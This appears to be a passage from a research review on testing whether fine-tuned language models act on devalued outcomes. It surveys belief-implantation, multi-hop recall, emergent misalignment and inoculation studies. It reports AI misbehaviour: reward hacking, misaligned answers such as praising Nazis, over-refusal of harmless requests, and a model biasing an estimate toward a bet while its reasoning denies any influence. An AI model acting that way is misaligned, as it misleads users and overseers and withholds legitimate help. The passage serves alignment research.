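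One of the claims the models were trained on was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models acted on most of the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, even though the tasks looked nothing like the training documents. They also used the claims in estimates several steps of reasoning away, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Devaluation requires similar transfer from reading about something to acting on it.

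A persuasive prompt worked about as well as training on these tasks, but prompted models often gave up the belief under pressure. Trained models mostly kept it, even when the researchers told them they had learned something false and should answer from first principles. The exceptions were beliefs that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Devaluation documents should therefore be plausible, since a model will probably accept that a gift card has expired more readily than that gold is worthless.

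Training a model on documents about a single claim can also damage unrelated abilities. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that it made Qwen3-8B worse at telling real things from invented ones. As an alternative, they trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, always with the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt, and the model then tended to believe whatever appeared there. On simple questions about new claims, it answered as if the claim were true 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model, though it backed down under challenge more often than a model trained on the claim itself. An experimenter could use the same weights to devalue X in one test and Y in another, so damage from training could not explain a difference between the two tests. But this would not be weight-update devaluation, because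 the outcome's new value would be in the prompt, as it is for a told copy.

Slocum and colleagues studied facts and left open whether values can be implanted as deeply. Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test) as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed every check of the belief, speaking favourably of reward hacking, defending that view in debate, and approving of reward hacking in its own work.

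The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack, which normally makes a model misbehave in other ways too (emergent misalignment, the subject of the next section). This side effect was stronger than in reward hackers not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. It should have been weaker if the model had really come to see reward hacking as acceptable. Including a prompt with much the same message during reinforcement learning did prevent the side effect.

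Documents did steer later training when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, an association the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more reliably than they can override old ones. Devaluation always has to override an association, because the first phase taught the model that X is good. Their test measured how a belief shapes later training, and a devaluation test has no such later training, so their result doesn't show that devaluation by documents would fail. It does show that a model can give the intended answers about an outcome without having changed in the way the experimenter intended.

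The training text doesn't have to state the belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set reflected a single belief about the self, such as being incapable or worthless, but rarely named it. The models then answered a questionnaire with six options per question, one for each belief in the study. On kinds of question not covered in training, they chose the option that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%.

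The beliefs also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks:

- Models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than models trained to believe they were capable, by 7 to 16 percentage points. On questions that both could answer correctly, they did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.
- Models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own less often than models trained to believe they were worthy, by 7 to 15 points.
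- Training on being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour. On the questionnaire, it increased "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

The effect was strongest when the model produced the reactions as its own replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift on the questionnaire was 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies and 11 when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Having the model express disappointment at X might therefore work better than having it read that X is disappointing.

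However, this could make the devaluation less selective, because a model trained to express disappointment at X may come to express it about everything. The instilled beliefs were largely independent of the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how much each model favoured a reply after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular.

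### Recalling which action leads there

The model must also retrieve the action-outcome link when it chooses, and it may recall a fact in answer to one question but not another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports experiments in which small models learned facts, such as capital cities, from ordinary sentences and then had to complete a differently worded request ending in a colon. Pythia-410M got 2% right, Pythia-1.4B 27% and Qwen2.5-1.5B 48%.

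The researchers then repeated the training with the same sentences, but moved the model's internal state towards the state that another form of request produces. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 99%, even though the test used a form of request that the adjustment had not used. Since the sentences were the same both times, the models had failed earlier because of how they learned to retrieve the facts.

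For devaluation, this means testing the link in the same format as the choice. A model that correctly completes "The left door leads to" may not retrieve X when the prompt only describes two doors and asks for a decision. If it then goes left, it looks habitual because it failed to recall where the door leads. Schulz and Scheuber describe a similar ambiguity in psychiatric research, where patients in a devaluation study knew less about which response produced which outcome. Poor knowledge of those links could explain the patients' behaviour just as well as excessive habit could.

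### Putting the two together

Suppose the model has learned that the left door leads to X and that X is worthless. Finding the left door's value is then a two-hop question, in which the answer to the first question (where does the door lead?) is the subject of the second (what is that worth?).

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can answer questions that require combining two facts learned separately. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on the individual facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so the models could learn how to combine facts. They kept the combined questions for the other 243 pairs for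 testing.

The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and when they could reason in writing, they usually gave correct answers to new questions that combined those facts. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, and they gave the right city no higher a probability than a city picked at random from the other answers.

The researchers tried two remedies in Llama 3 8B, and neither helped. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if it stores the first in a later layer than the second. They therefore forced the model to store the facts in the right order. Separately, they trained it to represent the middle term (Hay) while reading the question.

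Immediate answers did beat chance in three other conditions:

- Both facts appeared in the prompt.
- Both facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model then learns to jump straight from the first item to the last.
- The model learned only the first fact from fine-tuning and already knew the second. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, it could sometimes name that person's favourite language's creator. Accuracy averaged about 20%, although the models knew about 65% of the second facts on their own.

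The same-document result is weaker evidence than it seems that devaluation would change a model's actions. In the first phase, the left door, X and X's reward all occur in the same episodes, so the model could learn to associate the door directly with the reward. Like a stored value in Q-learning, that association would still reflect the old reward after the experimenter retrains the value of X.

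*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for the failures. To answer the second half of a two-hop question, a model reads the middle term in its middle layers. Fine-tuning, however, mostly teaches the model to produce the middle term as a word near the output, which is too late for the second step. When Shi copied the model's own representation of the correct middle term into the middle layers, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28% to about 55% with no further training, so the model could already do the second step when it had the right input.

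Shi then built this into training by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here h(d) is the model's internal state after reading a description, such as "the country that Lena is a citizen of", and e(o) is the original model's state after reading the country's name in a neutral sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first fact gave 30% accuracy on two-hop questions in all three models tested. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, compared with 51% to 54% when the models answered questions on the same chains using only what they knew before fine-tuning.

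| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, separate documents | chance (Balesni and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, same document | above chance (Balesni and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | Already known | about 20% (Balesni and colleagues), 30% (Shi) |
| Already known | Fine-tuning | 81% to 89% (Shi) |
| Already known | Already known | 51% to 54% (Shi) |

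Weight-update devaluation mostly resembles the first row of the table, because the model learns about the door in one phase and about X's new value in another. An experimenter could make it resemble the fourth row instead by choosing an action whose outcome the model already knows from its original training and changing only the outcome's value.

Some of the high accuracy in that row, however, may come from the models giving the new answer to any similar question. The correct answer to those questions was the exact phrase that the fine-tuning had repeated 40 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models also correctly answered only 26% to 42% of related questions that they had previously got right. In a devaluation test, giving the new answer this broadly would be direct overwrite. For example, a model that has learned to say "worthless" about X might say it about both doors.

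A model that has learned to combine facts can later lose the ability. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language. They tested two-hop questions whose middle terms had never served as middle terms in training, and an ordinary eight-layer transformer got at most 1.2% of them right. They then designed networks that process the text twice and pass the middle term to the second round as if it were an input word. When they trained one version to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% across six runs. The network could still recall both facts during the decline, so checking each fact separately would not have revealed the problem.

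A model that reasons in writing doesn't need this kind of handover, because it writes the middle term down and then reads it as ordinary input. But larger models can increasingly answer correctly without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests on facts the models already knew, using questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Newer models may well do better, but success with familiar facts doesn't guarantee success with facts learned in fine-tuning.

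The extra text didn't need to contain any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% without the extra text and 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. In a devaluation test without reasoning, the amount of text between the question and the choice should therefore be the same before and after devaluation.

Because the results depend so much on written reasoning, experimenters should run the devaluation test both with and without it. If the model avoids the left door only when it reasons, it probably has the two facts but can't combine them without writing out its reasoning. Direct overwrite is a less likely explanation, since it would usually affect immediate choices too. If the model avoids the door only when it chooses immediately, the new training may have altered a reflex.

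Some evidence suggests that reasoning can switch a model from an outdated value to a current one. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an agent that read a history in its prompt and then decided whether to move a file. In one set of tests, the file's lock status changed during the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the old status. It moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and in 4 where it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. Another model stopped moving locked files when it reasoned, but did not move unlocked ones any more often.

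The written reasoning then largely determined the action. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning written for an unlocked file, it moved the locked file in 39 cases. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed made almost no difference. An experimenter could use the same swap after devaluation. If a model from before devaluation avoids the left door when given the devalued model's reasoning, that reasoning is enough to cause the change, and the experimenter can look for where X appears in it.

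### Choosing by the outcome

A model can also rank one outcome above another without acting on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models by varying the prompts, with no training. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were coherent, in that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with 94% accuracy on average.

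The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt stated that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each task had two versions, one offering an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two resulting texts without knowing which outcome had been offered for each.

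| What the researchers compared | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to try harder improved the text, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models had not ignored the sponsor's offer.

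In the study, a better essay only raised the chance of winning, so the result doesn't show that models ignore outcomes in general. Going through a door determines the outcome immediately, which is closer to the direct choices in which the preferences did appear. Still, the result is a reason not to confirm a devaluation only by asking the model what it prefers. If the test will measure effort, the check that the devaluation worked should also measure it.

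In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that outcomes can influence a model's behaviour when a small change in its answer would bring them about. They also varied only the prompt. In one test, a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. When that side was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. In an exploratory experiment with agents, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

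Throughout Claude's revisions, its summarised reasoning included claims that the estimate was honest and unaffected by the bet. An experimenter therefore can't rule out that X influenced a choice just because the reasoning doesn't mention X or includes a denial of its influence.

A model's choice may also depend on the action itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. They tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising a list. If the left door leads to X through less tedious work, a model might keep choosing it after X has lost its value. A and B should therefore require similar work.

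In other cases, a network may contain information about an action's value that doesn't control its choice. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models on a small grid maze and a simulated shopping site. They trained a linear probe to read the relative value of the available actions from each model's internal activity. In 34% to 58% of maze decisions, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. On the shopping site, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

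The probe itself may have combined information that the model holds but never combines. In the maze, at least, it did better than a simple rule based on distance, and it detected when the agent needed a detour. Steering the model along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Steering it along a direction based on how its activity naturally changes with value worked better, and raised the average shopping reward of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.358 to 0.452. The models' weights stayed the same, so the study doesn't show what devaluation training would do. But it suggests that language models, like Nijjer's agents, can contain information that they don't use when they act.

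Among these studies of choice, only one trained the weights to change a preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model to have chosen levels of risk aversion. The model picked between investments that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, a measure of risk. A simple way to score an investment is

U = expected return − λ × (standard deviation)²

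where a higher λ means a stronger dislike of risk. Take one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. With λ at 1 the scores are 0.04 and 0.08, so the riskier portfolio wins. With λ at 4 they are 0.01 and −0.04, so the safer one wins.

After fine-tuning, the model's choices closely matched the intended risk preferences, and the preferences carried over to menus left out of the training. So training can give a model a preference that it applies to new choices. But this is easier than devaluation. The model was trained on choices between investments, whereas devaluation training leaves out the choice that the experimenter will test. Each menu also listed what every option would bring, so the model didn't have to recall which action leads to which outcome.

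Buchanan and Foster's measure of preference, the gap between the scores that a language model gives to two answers, would be useful in a devaluation test. At the standard setting for randomness, a model with a gap of 3 in favour of the left door chooses it over the right door about 95% of the time. If devaluation reduces the gap to 2, the figure falls to 88%. An experimenter who recorded only the model's most likely answer would see "left" both times and miss the change.

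The gap can also shift for reasons unrelated to devaluation. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how much a model favoured it. The prompts before and after devaluation should therefore offer the same options, with each door listed first equally often.

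## How far does fine-tuning spread to behaviour that nobody trained?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. A model trained to dislike X might therefore become less willing to go through any door, whether or not it knows where the door leads. The best-studied example of this is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

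### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

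To measure this, the researchers had another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the share of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

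Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control datasets from the original experiment:

- In the secure version, users made the same requests and the assistant wrote safe code.
- In the educational version, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security.

Neither version made the model broadly misaligned. The secure version shows that training on programming requests is not enough to cause the effect. The educational version shows that learning to write insecure code is not enough either, because it kept the assistant's answers the same and changed only the requests. The intent implied by the code therefore matters as well as its content. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program suggests bad intentions, whereas giving a teacher the example they asked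 for does not.

Later results suggest that this control can also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and then worded the test questions like requests for class material. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, the educational version was, if anything, the more misaligned of the two, at 4.5% to 8.0% against 1.8% to 5.2%. Giving a harmless reason for the behaviour may sometimes limit the spread to certain prompts rather than prevent it.

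The training examples ended with the assistant's code and never showed what happened to its users. The model's answers about money and politics still changed, so fine-tuning can greatly change an untrained action without the model using any knowledge of that action's consequences.

### A character the model already had

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for this spread. In the first, the training data is evidence about what kind of author the assistant is. The network already has a representation of an author's character that it uses on every subject, so revising it changes the network's answers everywhere. In the second, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because the weights that produce insecure code also affect other behaviour (the gradient overlap described earlier).

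To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap that random directions would give. These directions span what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

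Removing a subspace from the network's internal state **h** means subtracting the part of **h** that lies within it:

**h**′ = **h** − **UU**ᵀ**h**

The columns of **U** are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If **h** is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, **h**′ is (0, 4). Nadaf applied this operation at different points while fine-tuning the model on bad advice, and also added the subspace to a model with no harmful training.

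| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the untouched model | rises with the dose to 45.4% | no misalignment with a random direction |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
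| Remove the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning | falls by about 36% | no fall with a random subspace |

The first two results are good evidence that the subspace matters, because Nadaf extracted it before the misaligned models existed and random subspaces had no such effect. The third result suggests that the network can learn to use these directions through weight changes that do not lie along them. Filtering the gradient could therefore fail completely to prevent spread in a devaluation experiment. The activation and gradient experiments trained different parts of the network, so each is comparable only with its own control.

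Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, and its score for that trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would make the 0% less impressive. All the results come from one model, at one size, with one method of fine-tuning.

Intent explained only a small part of the push towards misaligned answers at the start of training. The first weight update on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder in that direction than the first update on the educational version did, but the difference was about 7% of the push they had in common. An update on ordinary, harmless chat pushed in the same direction at least as strongly. The second explanation is therefore still needed, since much of the early movement seems to come from fine-tuning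 on almost any text.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training prompts. They measured distance as how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its average activity on the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so the relationship for single questions is probably looser. If fine-tuning simply gave the model a bad character, we might expect it to behave badly about equally on all subjects. When the researchers prompted the original models to act evil, distance showed no consistent relationship with harm.

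The same training content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

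Other evidence suggests that misalignment caused by different datasets depends on some of the same model components, at least when the datasets are similar. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful advice, one each for medicine, finance and extreme sports. They then identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random sets of heads had a smaller effect in every case. Considerable misalignment remained, so these heads don't account for all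 of it, and the test used only nine questions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Haseeb and Tahir used only advice datasets, and Li and colleagues also found very similar misalignment directions in models trained on medical and financial advice. The direction from insecure code looked different. The remaining disagreement is with Nadaf's broader claim, because the persona subspace appeared in code as well as in advice. For now, it seems likely that fine-tuning uses representations the model already has, and that which ones it uses and where the effects appear depend on the data.

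Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a model could learn narrow harmful data without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Models that learned the data better, as measured by training loss, generally behaved worse elsewhere. They tried many learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but no run stayed much better aligned than others that had learned the data equally well. They also suggest that some of the misalignment may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training.

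### Spread without an obvious meaning

With insecure code, the direction of the spread makes sense in hindsight. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tried to predict the direction of spread and failed. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, in line with those regions' politics.

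Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights, and both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model had almost always answered 9. When Terry asked for reasons, the answers were often contradictory or meaningless. For example, one copy explained its support for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

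Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions of any kind, which the original model avoided, or may have become less coherent and started answering partly at random. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does show why a second training set is valuable. With the coastal copy alone, a rise in support for abortion could have seemed to confirm the hypothesis. A devaluation experimenter could make the same mistake on finding that a model avoids the left door after learning that X is bad.

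Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that separates changes in behaviour from this kind of damage. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. They then tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the training data. The score for each behaviour is

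Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the rates of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 50% to 75% gives a score of 0.5, because the rate has covered half of the distance to 100%.

The controls scored close to zero, so training on the same prompts with good answers did not produce the effect. With the harmful answers, the average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to the model, because it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability and became incoherent more often. Refusals fell by about 6 points in Ministral and rose by about 4 in one of the Gemma models. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

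A single misalignment rate missed many of these changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A general test of good behaviour could likewise miss a change that matters for devaluation, such as a new reluctance to enter rooms.

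### Controlling what spreads

Inoculation prompting is one way to reduce the spread while keeping what the training was meant to teach. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leave it out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a dataset in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals.

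For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its misalignment elsewhere almost disappeared. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any bad behaviour had no such effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that if the instruction already makes the model behave badly, training has little left to change, so the behaviour need not become the model's default. In their experiments, the instructions that produced the most bad behaviour in the original model also tended to work best as inoculations. This could also explain the educational control, because a request for insecure code already makes the model likely to write it.

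The most important failure of inoculation is that the behaviour can come back. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could also bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions do this most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training.

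Diluting the harmful data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format its answers as Python code, 25% were misaligned. Training a model on its own outputs sometimes reduced this hidden misalignment but did not reliably remove it.

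Short inoculation prompts also work less well on realistic data. When the training examples contain subtle reward hacking, with plausible code and reasoning that conceal hard-coded test answers, much of the resulting misalignment remains after a simple instruction to reward hack. A long prompt adapted from the one that generated the data can remove it. The short instruction probably doesn't identify the behaviour precisely enough, though a long prompt might also work by reducing how much the model learns overall. Wichers and colleagues add that the experimenter has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, that longer training can weaken the protection, and that inoculation sometimes makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

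Concept ablation fine-tuning acts on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) found directions in that activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence. They removed these directions while training on insecure code and restored them afterwards. Misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another, and both could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not achieve the same result, so the method did more than slow down learning.

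That is a more useful outcome than Nadaf's, where the trained behaviour disappeared along with the spread. But a researcher has to inspect the candidate directions and decide which to remove, and the network may learn to represent a blocked concept in another way.

### Caution at the doors

In weight-update devaluation, the effects of fine-tuning are most likely to spread as general caution, much like the over-refusal described earlier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that a safety-trained model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, for example, because the wording sounds violent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the order of training can affect general ability. Models that learned to refuse unsafe requests first, and questions beyond their knowledge second, lost a good deal of this ability, while the reverse order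 largely preserved it.

Training a model to refuse some questions does not always make it refuse others. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), two of the training methods made models decline 84% to 95% of the questions they could not answer from an image, and the researchers detected no extra refusals on a harmless control. The experimenter therefore has to measure spread in each case.

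If caution reduces the rates of A, B and an unrelated action, such as opening a window, by the same amount, there is no selective drop. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that the fall could be uneven. If the prompt for the left door resembles the devaluation data more closely than the prompt for the right door, the model might choose A in 50 trials out of 100 instead of 90, and B in 70 instead of 90. The selective drop, A's fall minus B's, would then be 40 − 20 = 20 trials in 100, even if the model had not learned where either door led.

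Before the second phase, the experimenter could check for this risk by comparing the original model's internal activity on each of the two door prompts with its activity on the devaluation data. The experimenter could then reword the prompts until both are about equally close to that data. However, Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably, and distance did not predict these changes. The experimenter would therefore also need many differently worded prompts for each door.

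Each trial's record should also distinguish a refusal or an incoherent reply from a clear decision to stay put. Otherwise, when only one door is open, all three would count as not going through it.

Inoculation might reduce the caution, although this extrapolates from experiments on other traits. The experimenter could add "You are an extremely cautious assistant" to the devaluation prompts and leave it out of the test. An instruction that already described X as worthless would be a mistake, because it would make the model less likely to learn X's new value. Even with a suitable instruction, the caution could return when a test prompt resembled the training prompts, so the experimenter would need to test the unrelated action with prompts in that style too.

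## If the action becomes rarer, which controls show that the outcome was the reason?

An agent that stops going through the left door after training at X may have forgotten how to, become more cautious, or learned to avoid red walls. To tell whether X's lower value was the cause instead, the experimenter needs to train several copies of the same network in slightly different ways, so that each explanation predicts a different pattern of choices.

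### Three copies of one network

Animal experiments have to compare different individuals, but an experimenter can copy a network exactly. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used exact copies to recreate the learned-helplessness experiments, in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel and a second dog received the same shocks whatever it did. In place of the dogs, two copies of a small language model received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in all of the first eight pairs. Since the copies in each pair began with identical weights, the difference had to come from whether the rewards depended on the answers, or from chance.

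The experimenter trains a network until it reliably goes through whichever door is open, then saves a checkpoint and makes three copies of it.

- One copy receives training that makes X worthless.
- One receives the same amount of training that makes Y worthless.
- One receives sham training, which has the same length and form but changes neither outcome's value.

The experimenter then freezes all three copies and gives them the same test. The selective drop is

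½ [(B_X − A_X) + (A_Y − B_Y)]

where A_X is the rate of action A in the copy with X devalued, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Each bracket is the rate of the unaffected action minus the rate of the affected one. This is the earlier measure, A's fall minus B's fall, adapted to two copies so that it no longer needs a measurement from before devaluation. If the agent has always preferred the left door, that preference makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger, and the two effects roughly cancel.

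The rates in this table are invented.

| What happened | Copy | A | B | Unaffected minus affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids the devalued outcome | X devalued | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| | Y devalued | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| The agent has forgotten a good deal | X devalued | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| | Y devalued | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The selective drop is 0.44 for the first agent and 0.02 for the second. An experimenter who measured only A before and after devaluing X would have seen a large fall in both agents.

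The sham copy shows where the rest of the fall comes from. Suppose the first agent took both actions at a rate of 0.90 before the second phase, and its sham copy now takes both at 0.78. Further training of any kind has then lowered the rate by 0.12. The unaffected actions in the devalued copies average 0.73, so making an outcome worthless has lowered the rate of even these actions by another 0.05, perhaps through general caution. The affected actions average 0.29, which is 0.44 below the unaffected ones, and this difference is the selective drop.

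Comparing a trained model only with its untrained original can be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained models to hold beliefs about themselves, and also trained copies of three models on neutral replies to the same situations. The neutral replies made the models choose "worthy" answers more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on the belief of being worthy added another 5 to 17 points. Without the neutral copies, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the belief.

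Sham training must change the network about as much as devaluation does. If the agent already collects the reward at X every time and still earns 1 for it, a method such as GRPO barely changes the weights, so the sham copy won't have the damage that retraining causes in the devalued copies. The experimenter could reward a neutral new habit at X, such as pressing a button before collecting the reward, and check that the sham copy's outputs differ from the original's about as much as the devalued copies' outputs do. For a language model, the sham documents could describe X's colour or history, like the harmless control datasets in research on emergent misalignment. Any anchoring method must be applied identically to every copy.

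Two sham copies are better still, one trained on neutral material about X and the other on neutral material about Y. The same formula should then give a result close to 0. If it doesn't, training on an outcome is enough to favour one door over the other, regardless of any change in the outcome's value.

### Swapping where the doors lead

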